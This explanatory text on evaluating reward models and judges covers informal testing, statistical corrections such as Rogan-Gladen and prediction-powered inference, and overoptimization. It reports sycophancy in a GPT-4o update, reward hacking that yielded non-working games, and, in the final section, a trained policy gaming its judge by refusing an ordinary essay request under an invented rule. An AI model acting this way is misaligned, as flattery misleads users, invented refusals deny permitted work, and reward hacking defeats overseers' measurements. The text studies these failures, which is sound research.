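A check with fixed questions finds only the problems that someone thought to ask about. In an informal check, people use the model freely and note anything that seems wrong, so they can find kinds of error that nobody had listed.

The first version of CogEvol's reward judged interactive pages only by how they looked. Training on it produced games that looked finished but didn't work. Testers who tried pages by hand found 6 of 24 unusable before the team fixed the reward and 3 of 30 afterwards. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the two checks used different prompts and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.16. The testers also found pages that mixed languages or had badly stacked layouts. These problems persisted after the fix, which the team attributes to the reward not measuring them.

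Reading flagged cases can also reveal faults in an automatic filter. The CogEvol team's filter for training pages recognised sliders but not other valid controls, such as menus and checkboxes. The team found the fault by looking through the rejected pages, and recovered 4,412 of them.

OpenAI had an informal warning before it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

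Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It chose to launch based on the favourable metrics despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

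The favourable metrics may have had the same bias as the training. OpenAI's update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also depended on what users liked. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the new reward and the test would favour a flattering model, and a larger test would have made the misleading result look more certain.

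OpenAI has since said that it will block launches because of qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. The GPT-4o case alone doesn't show how often blocking a launch would be right, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. But even a vague concern can be a reason to run a more specific test. Testers who think a model has become too agreeable could write prompts in which the user is plainly mistaken, then ask other people to compare the old and new models' answers without knowing which is which.

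## Can a small human sample correct a reward model's scores?

People can correct a reward model's average score by labelling a small random sample of the responses it has graded. This removes the bias but saves few labels. The best reward models reach about 70% accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes. At that accuracy, 50 human labels combined with 1,000 reward-model verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 60 human labels alone.

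Developers collect small human samples for two purposes. The first is to estimate how often the reward model is right, as in an ordinary hand check. The second is to estimate how good a policy is when the reward model grades thousands of its responses and people grade only a few. The corrections below mainly serve the second purpose. Verdicts that people haven't checked hardly help with the first, because you can't tell from a verdict alone whether it is right.

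### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses and 700 of them score above the reward model's pass mark. The share of good responses is 70% only if the reward model's two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. Its sensitivity is the share of good responses that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. If T is the true share of good responses, then

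pass rate = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the good responses that pass, and the second counts the bad ones that slip through. Solving for T gives

T = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges, and it works equally well for a reward model with a pass mark.

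With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected rate is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%. At that rate, about 667 of 1,000 responses are good and 333 are bad. About 600 of the good ones and 100 of the bad ones pass, which matches the observed pass rate of 70%.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the policy. This reward model's pass rate is too high for any policy with fewer than 75% good responses and too low for any policy with more. Pass rates also differ less between policies than the true rates do. Two policies with true rates of 60% and 70% would have pass rates of 66% and 72%.

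In practice, sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from human labels, and their errors carry over. Write J for sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. With n responses graded by the reward model, and human labels on m₁ good and m₀ bad responses, the standard error of T is about

√(pass rate × (1 − pass rate)/n + (1 − T)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + T² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁) / J.

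With 50 labels of each kind, the three terms under the root are 0.00021, 0.00047 and 0.00080. Dividing the root by J, which is 0.6, gives a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. If the developer had ignored the reward model and counted the good responses in a random sample of 100, the margin would have been 9 points. Having the reward model grade a million responses instead of 1,000 would only reduce the corrected score's margin to about 12 points, because it removes only the first term.

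### When the correction pays

The correction beats human labels alone only if the reward model is quite accurate. Lee and colleagues work out the condition for a very large number of graded responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the correction does better when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. When the rate is closer to 0% or 100%, human labels alone are already precise.

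Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena votes. None met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Whether a judge meets it also depends on the task. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it for estimating GPT-4's win rate.

Correcting a good judge's scores with too few human labels can make a ranking less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using human labels on 10% of the comparisons to correct the win rates, and repeated this over 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never put all six models in the right order, while the corrected ones did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw win rates gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected ones in only 46%. The raw order was already nearly right,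 so the correction mostly added noise. When 40% of the comparisons had human labels, the corrected order was right in 75% of splits and the raw order in 61%.

A developer who can choose how many good and bad responses to label should divide the labels unevenly. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of roughly

m₀/m₁ = (1/pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)).

In the example, this means labeling 43 bad responses and 57 good ones, which hardly changes the margin. The gain is larger when most responses are bad. If only 40% had passed, the formula would put 72 of the 100 labels on bad responses, and the margin would fall from 18 points to 16. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten responses of each kind to get rough error rates.

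Nobody knows which responses are good before labelling them, so if 67% are good, a labeller would need to read about 150 random responses to find 50 bad ones. Choosing responses by the reward model's output would distort the error rates that the labels are meant to measure. Dividing the labels unevenly between good and bad responses is therefore practical mainly when a stock of labelled responses already exists.

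### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It doesn't need sensitivity or specificity, because it measures the average error directly:

estimate = reward model's pass rate on the unlabelled responses + average of (human label − reward model's verdict) on the labelled ones.

Suppose the reward model passes 70% of 950 unlabelled responses. On another 50, it passes 37 (74%) and a person passes 35 (70%). The person's pass rate is 4 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 4 points = 66%. The human labels alone would have given 70%. But the reward model's pass rate was higher on those 50 than on the other 950, which suggests that the 50 were slightly better responses than the rest, and the method partly adjusts for that.

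If the reward model is poor, the gap varies so much from item to item that the result can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the reward model a weight, λ:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled responses + λ × (reward model's pass rate on the unlabelled responses − its pass rate on the labelled ones).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 removes the reward model from the estimate. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts track the human labels. For the reward model in the example, that weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 68%.

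These are the 95% margins for that reward model if people label a random 100 of the 1,000 responses:

| Method | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| Reward model's raw pass rate | 2.8 points, but around the wrong value |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 12.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 9.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 7.5 points |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest margin of error, but its range of 67.2% to 72.8% is the only one that excludes the true rate, which is just below it at 66.7%.

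Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds generally. In large samples, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and the two are equally precise only if the judge is perfect. They also estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three other models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes on 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. In some cases, none of the intervals computed from the judges' raw verdicts contained the true win rate.

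But the textbook formula gives an interval only about 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the judges seem to have saved no labels. Their verdicts were only weakly related to the votes, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

A reward model's raw score usually holds more information than a pass or fail, and prediction-powered inference can use that extra information. Chen and colleagues fit a curve that predicts the average human label from the score, apply it to every response, and then add the average remaining error on the labelled responses. In their simulations, a flexible curve gave narrower intervals than a straight line when the relationship between score and label was not linear.

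All these formulas assume that the choice of responses to label doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

### How many labels a reward model can save

The gain from PPI++ depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between the reward model's verdicts and the human labels. If people label n of N responses, each label is worth

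1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels used alone. With 50 labels, 1,000 responses and a ρ² of 0.4, this is 1 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.95), or 1.61, so the 50 labels do the work of about 81. Grading a million responses would raise the figure only to 83.

For preference pairs, we can convert accuracy into ρ². If each side wins half the time and the reward model errs equally often on both, ρ is twice the accuracy minus one:

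| Reward model's accuracy | ρ² | What 50 labels are worth, with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 59 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 66 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 76 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 128 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 217 |

Adding a reward model's scores to a small human sample helps only a little unless the model is much more accurate than reward models are on ordinary human preferences. Where disagreement among people caps measured accuracy at 73% to 84%, 50 human votes combined with the scores are at most as informative as about 63 to 89 votes alone.

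Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 for pass-or-fail labels. In the simulations, each human label used with a judge at that level was worth an average of 1.57 human labels alone. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. A reward model with 70% accuracy on preference pairs has a ρ² below 0.2.

The formula also shows why unlabelled verdicts add little to a hand check of the reward model's own accuracy. Prediction-powered inference can use the model's confidence here to predict whether each verdict is right. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the pairs where it is confident and 60% of the rest, and each group makes up half the pairs. Confidence then explains only 12% of the variation in correctness (ρ² = 0.12), so 50 labels combined with the unlabelled verdicts are about as informative as 56 labels alone.

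*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a more general limit for pass-or-fail grading that combines randomly sampled human labels with any number of verdicts from a judge. If the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The limit applies when a new model is better than the judge, which is when developers most want help.

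With random labels and unlimited graded responses, Lee and colleagues' condition for Rogan-Gladen to be worth using reduces to ρ² > 0.5. So Rogan-Gladen can't beat the human labels alone wherever Dorner and colleagues' limit applies.

A judge can agree with people often and still provide no information about which responses are good, so high agreement doesn't remove the limit. Suppose that 90% of a model's responses are good and a judge passes 90% at random. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time and its average score is exactly right, but its verdicts don't reduce the number of human labels needed. The developer doesn't know that the judge's bias is zero, and finding out takes as many labels as measuring the success rate directly.

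A weaker judge can reverse the ranking of two stronger models. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while model A gets the same 80 and five more right, and model B gets the same 80 and 15 more right. If the judge grades by its own answers, it marks only those extra answers wrong, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%. Their true scores are 85% for A and 95% for B.

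Dorner and colleagues measured how much a judge model could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chat models. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge cut the number by more than half only when the leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU the reduction was often well under half. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no always helped, but the reduction stayed under half for models about as good as the judge.

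The limit doesn't hold when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a specialised grader makes far fewer mistakes than the model it grades. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make one human label as useful as up to four. Reward models are specialised graders, so some may make few enough mistakes on checkable tasks such as mathematics. The limit also doesn't formally apply to a policy with a 50% win rate and a reward model that is 75% accurate, because the reward model is right more often than the policy wins. But ρ² is only about 0.25 in that case, so the gain is still small.

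### Reusing labels for another policy

Labelling a fresh sample for every new policy is expensive, so evaluators may want to reuse an old one. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator for this, despite its wider margins of error, because it stays unbiased when the share of good responses changes, as long as the reward model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Suppose half of the old labelled responses were good, so the reward model from the example passed 60% of the whole old set. It now passes 70% of a new policy's responses. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct figure, 67%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10-point gap measured on the old set and gives 60%.

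But sensitivity and specificity can change a lot between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with known answers. Rogan-Gladen used one set of labels for both models, while PPI++ used labels on each model's own answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points:

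| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | PPI++, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Every estimate from raw verdicts or shared labels put Gemma behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The correction increased the error each time, because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the two models. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, close to guessing. PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated the lead threefold.

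Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing labels. A clear difference is a good reason not to share them, but sharing can fail even without one. In mathematics, shared labels gave a false result although the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that when the labels come from another model, only a weight of 1/J removes the bias, and that weight turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

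Training a policy on the reward model's scores is likely to change these rates too. If specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.4 during training while the share of good responses stays at 67%, the pass rate rises from 70% to 80%, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate based on the old labels is 83%. The developer would see a false gain of 16 points. Labeling a random sample of the trained policy's responses by hand would expose the change in specificity.

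### High agreement and false findings

Researchers often check a judge against a few human labels, report high agreement, and then run ordinary statistical tests on all of the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and found that high agreement did not prevent false positives. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as weighted kappa, a range that many researchers call "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For pass-or-fail labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

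A likely reason is that a small consistent bias looks like a real difference but barely lowers agreement, while random mistakes lower agreement and make real differences harder to detect. Suppose two policies both give good responses 70% of the time. The judge wrongly fails 5% of all responses from the first policy and wrongly passes 5% of all responses from the second. For each policy, it agrees with people 95% of the time, and kappa is about 0.88. But the judge's pass rates are 65% and 75%, and with 1,000 responses from each policy, that gap is almost five standard errors.

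Arawjo also produced a false finding from real data, using 860 essays by students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters' scores hardly differed between them (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores that six language models gave each essay. On 30 random essays per topic, the weighted kappa between this average and the raters' scores was 0.66, usually described as "substantial" agreement. A standard test on the models' scores then showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). On average, the models had scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low.

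With a correction based on prediction-powered inference, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random draws of the labelled essays, and the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of them, the rate expected when there is almost no real difference. Testing only the human labels avoided spurious differences just as well, but the correction was more precise. With it, 30 labels per topic gave about the same precision as 47 without it.

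Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt made a model's feedback shorter and better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge gave longer answers higher scores, so it rated the two versions almost equally. Its agreement with 15 human labels per version was 0.83. The corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). With other random draws, the correction turned "no difference" into a clear gain about 63% of the time, so 15 labels were often too few.

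The 15-item minimum in evalstats applies to these human labels too, because prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each policy or condition. None of these labels should have been used to tune the judge.

If the judge matches all 30 human labels, the measured gap is zero on every item and the method treats the judge as perfect. To correct for this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set for each condition, with the judge wrong once in each direction. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the interval widens enough to allow for mistakes that 30 labels could have missed.

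## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A more accurate reward model usually picks better responses in best-of-N sampling, but it doesn't reliably train a better policy. In the largest published comparison using reinforcement learning, very bad reward models produced bad policies, while decent and good ones produced policies of about the same quality. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy had a larger effect than a difference of nearly 20 points in benchmark accuracy.

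Such experiments are rare because each reward model needs its own training run. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the result may depend on choices such as the training algorithm and the amount of computation. If human approval is both the training signal and the final test, the same mistakes can affect both.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

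To test whether PPE predicts the outcome of training, Frick and colleagues had each of nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had written all the responses. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the winner of a preference pair, and a response of random rank became the loser. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't score new responses during training. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which:

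| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE correctness | Rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 |

Llama had a rating of 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement. Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy was rated 44 points above the worst, which means it would win about 56% of comparisons between them.

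Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings better than any other kind of measure, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be weak or nearly perfect. The reported figure is probably too high, because it is the best result from dozens of combinations of measure and subject.

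A single reward model can change a correlation computed from so few. Accuracy on the correctness questions correlates at 0.60 with the ratings in the table, but at only 0.33 when Athene-RM-70B is left out.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. But Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and when scores are similar, small differences may reflect tuning to the test more than quality. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a low score is a good sign.

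A reward model's score in its weaker subjects predicted the ratings slightly better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any subject in which the reward model is weak. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites this as a reason to design leaderboards that look for shortcomings instead of averaging scores. The idea is plausible, but nine models are too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.77.

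### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning give different answers

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test of best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model at an early stage of its training, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

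If the 113 models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would be 0.82 to 0.91. Many share training data or a starting model, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the link is clearly strong. The link may be weaker for better policies. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones got more of their 16 attempts right, so it mattered less which response a reward model picked. Even with a strong correlation, a lead on a benchmark may not carry over in full. CLoud's lead was much smaller in best-of-N sampling than on the benchmark.

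For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that scores the policy's new responses throughout training. They measured each policy on nine skill tests, where the untrained policy averaged 54.1:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from Tulu, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
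| Started from Tulu, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Started from Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores span 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them span only 1.2. The policy trained with the lowest-scoring reward model scored 60.2, slightly higher than the 59.8 of the policy trained with the highest-scoring one. One possible reason is that the nine tests measure skills that this kind of training can improve only by a limited amount. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from much of the same preference data without a reward model, scores 60.3.

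The last row has the three highest benchmark scores and the three best results in best-of-16 sampling, but the policies trained with its reward models barely improved. Two of these reward models had the same training data and settings as one in the first row, and the only stated difference was the starting model. The policies trained with these two reached 54.5 and 55.8, while the policy trained with the one in the first row reached 60.4.

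Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later training alone seems enough to cause trouble. Malik and colleagues saw the same gap when they weakened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the published reward model.

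That advice is based on three reward models and one policy, and the votes in Frick and colleagues' experiment don't support it. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B started from the same model as their policy and didn't improve it, while InternLM2-7B, from a different family, did. The results may differ because they trained with DPO, in which the reward model doesn't score what the policy writes later in training.

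The correlation in the PPO experiment depends almost entirely on which reward models we count. Across all 17, it is 0.72. Without the three trained on reversed labels, it is −0.72, because the mismatched models have high benchmark scores but produce poor policies. The nine in the first row show no clear relationship. A benchmark score can therefore identify a reward model that is unfit for training, but these results give little reason to prefer a score of 68 to one of 55.

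### Training finds the reward model's mistakes

A benchmark measures how often a reward model is wrong on a fixed set of responses. Training shifts the policy's responses towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented source. These are the worst responses, but the reward model scores them above all the others, which it ranks perfectly. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one of these responses, and the reward model misranks those pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-16 sampling will pick a response with an invented source 15% of the time, and best-of-100 sampling 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make invented sources even more frequent, because rewarding these responses makes them more common in the next batch.

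Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect, called overoptimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they trained a policy against one of these imitations, the policy's score from the imitation kept rising, while its score from the gold model rose at first and then fell. Most later experiments on the question have copied this design.

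Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the harm done by training a policy on it instead of on the gold model it imitates. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a different share of its labels reversed. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold score from training on the imitation with the gain from training on the gold model.

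The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models and ten sets of policies, so they are much less informative than 90 separate experiments. Accuracy was a poor guide for choosing a single reward model. The published figures imply that the most accurate of the nine imitations trained the best policy under PPO for at most four of the ten gold models.

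Part of the loss is unavoidable. Wen and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which

score = real quality + noise,

with both parts independent and normally distributed. A response with a high score then tends to be both better than average and luckier than average, and only the first part is worth having. In this model, the share of any gain in score that is real depends only on pairwise accuracy:

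real share = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

| True pairwise accuracy | Share of the gain in score that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If all of a reward model's errors were of this kind, its accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. More optimization would keep raising quality, though more slowly than the score. Quality can fall only if the reward model makes another kind of error, giving its highest scores to responses that are worse than average, as with the invented sources above.

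Wen and colleagues found that with one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-N selection grew stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every reward model trained to imitate the gold model, although the accuracies were similar. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model errs, but not whether its errors are among the responses with the highest scores.

They also looked for test pairs that would better predict the outcome. The most useful pairs for best-of-N sampling compared a middling response with a poor one. The most useful pairs for PPO compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy into the range where most responses are good. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to about 0.67. Replacing test prompts with reworded ones lowered it.

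### Equal accuracy, unequal learning signals

Earlier experiments, including those in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), found that more accurate reward models don't necessarily produce stronger language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Even when a reward model ranks every response correctly, the policy trained with it can learn slowly because the scores are too close together.

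Take a policy that writes three responses, A, B and C, equally often. Two reward models both rank them in the right order:

| Response | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Push from model 1 | Push from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.1 | +0.33 | +0.033 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.33 | −0.033 |

The push is how strongly one step of basic reinforcement learning raises or lowers a response's likelihood. It equals the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. Both reward models are 100% accurate, but the first produces pushes ten times larger. Its reward variance, Razin and colleagues' term for the variance of the scores, is 0.67, compared with 0.0067 for the second.

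They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. This happens when the model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, and its scores differ widely only for responses that the policy almost never writes.

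Variance also depends on the policy, so two policies can learn at different speeds from the same reward model. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for best-of-N, which helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts training results.

Normalization removes some of these differences. Rescaling each reward model's scores to the same overall spread corrects for a smaller scale, but it doesn't fix a model whose scores vary widely between prompts and hardly at all within one prompt. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, rescales the scores for each prompt separately, as Think-RM's training did, so A, B and C get the same values (+1.22, 0 and −1.22) under both models in the table.

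Even with GRPO, reward models that rank responses in the same correct order can train the policy differently. A third model that scores the responses 2.0, 1.8 and 0.0 also has them in the right order, but after normalization the values are +0.82, +0.59 and −1.41. Training with this model makes B more likely, whereas training with the first two left its probability unchanged. Normalization can also turn a trivial score difference between equally good responses into a reward as large as one for a real difference in quality.

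To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM's scores standing in for true quality. Five of their reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses by other models. A sixth had ArmoRM's ranking with the gaps compressed. They put all the scores on the same overall scale. These are four of the six, and ArmoRM itself:

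| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked responses perfectly but compressed the gaps between their scores improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models did better than ArmoRM, which defined true quality in the experiment. With longer training, the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could make the policy worse. Accuracy still matters, but mostly later in training, and developers often stop early to avoid overoptimization.

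After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, largely because the experiment included a reward model that ranked perfectly but was designed to make training slow. With only six reward models, the confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.98, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts but doesn't establish its size.

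The table also shows that benchmark accuracy can be misleading. The reward model in the third row is 13 points more accurate than the one in the first row on responses from models other than the one being trained, which are what benchmarks use. But it is seven points less accurate on the responses it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with reward models like this improved poorly and tended to be overoptimized.

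Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the policy's own responses. Their reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, so a model with more wrong labels was probably less accurate on every kind of response. Published reward models also differ in their training data, so testing them on the policy's own responses is more worthwhile.

### Do reasoning judges train better policies?

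Most tests of reasoning reward models measure only benchmark accuracy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also trained policies. Their gold standard was the ratings, from 0 to 9, that the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b gave to responses. They trained Qwen3 models of various sizes, some with reasoning and some without, to reproduce those ratings, then used these as reward models to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

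The reasoning judges first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then practised by reinforcement learning. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, did not predict what happened next:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Collapsed |
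| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 0.86 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning with imitation | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning with imitation | 0.89 | Kept rising |

All the policies eventually scored nearly the maximum with the judge that trained them. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7B) peaked higher and then declined less than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

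The responses show that a reasoning judge of 4B or more does not cure overoptimization, although these scores alone suggest that it does. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, refused on the ground that "platform policy" forbade writing essays. It then added a false marker for the end of the response, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from this policy and found the same strategy throughout.

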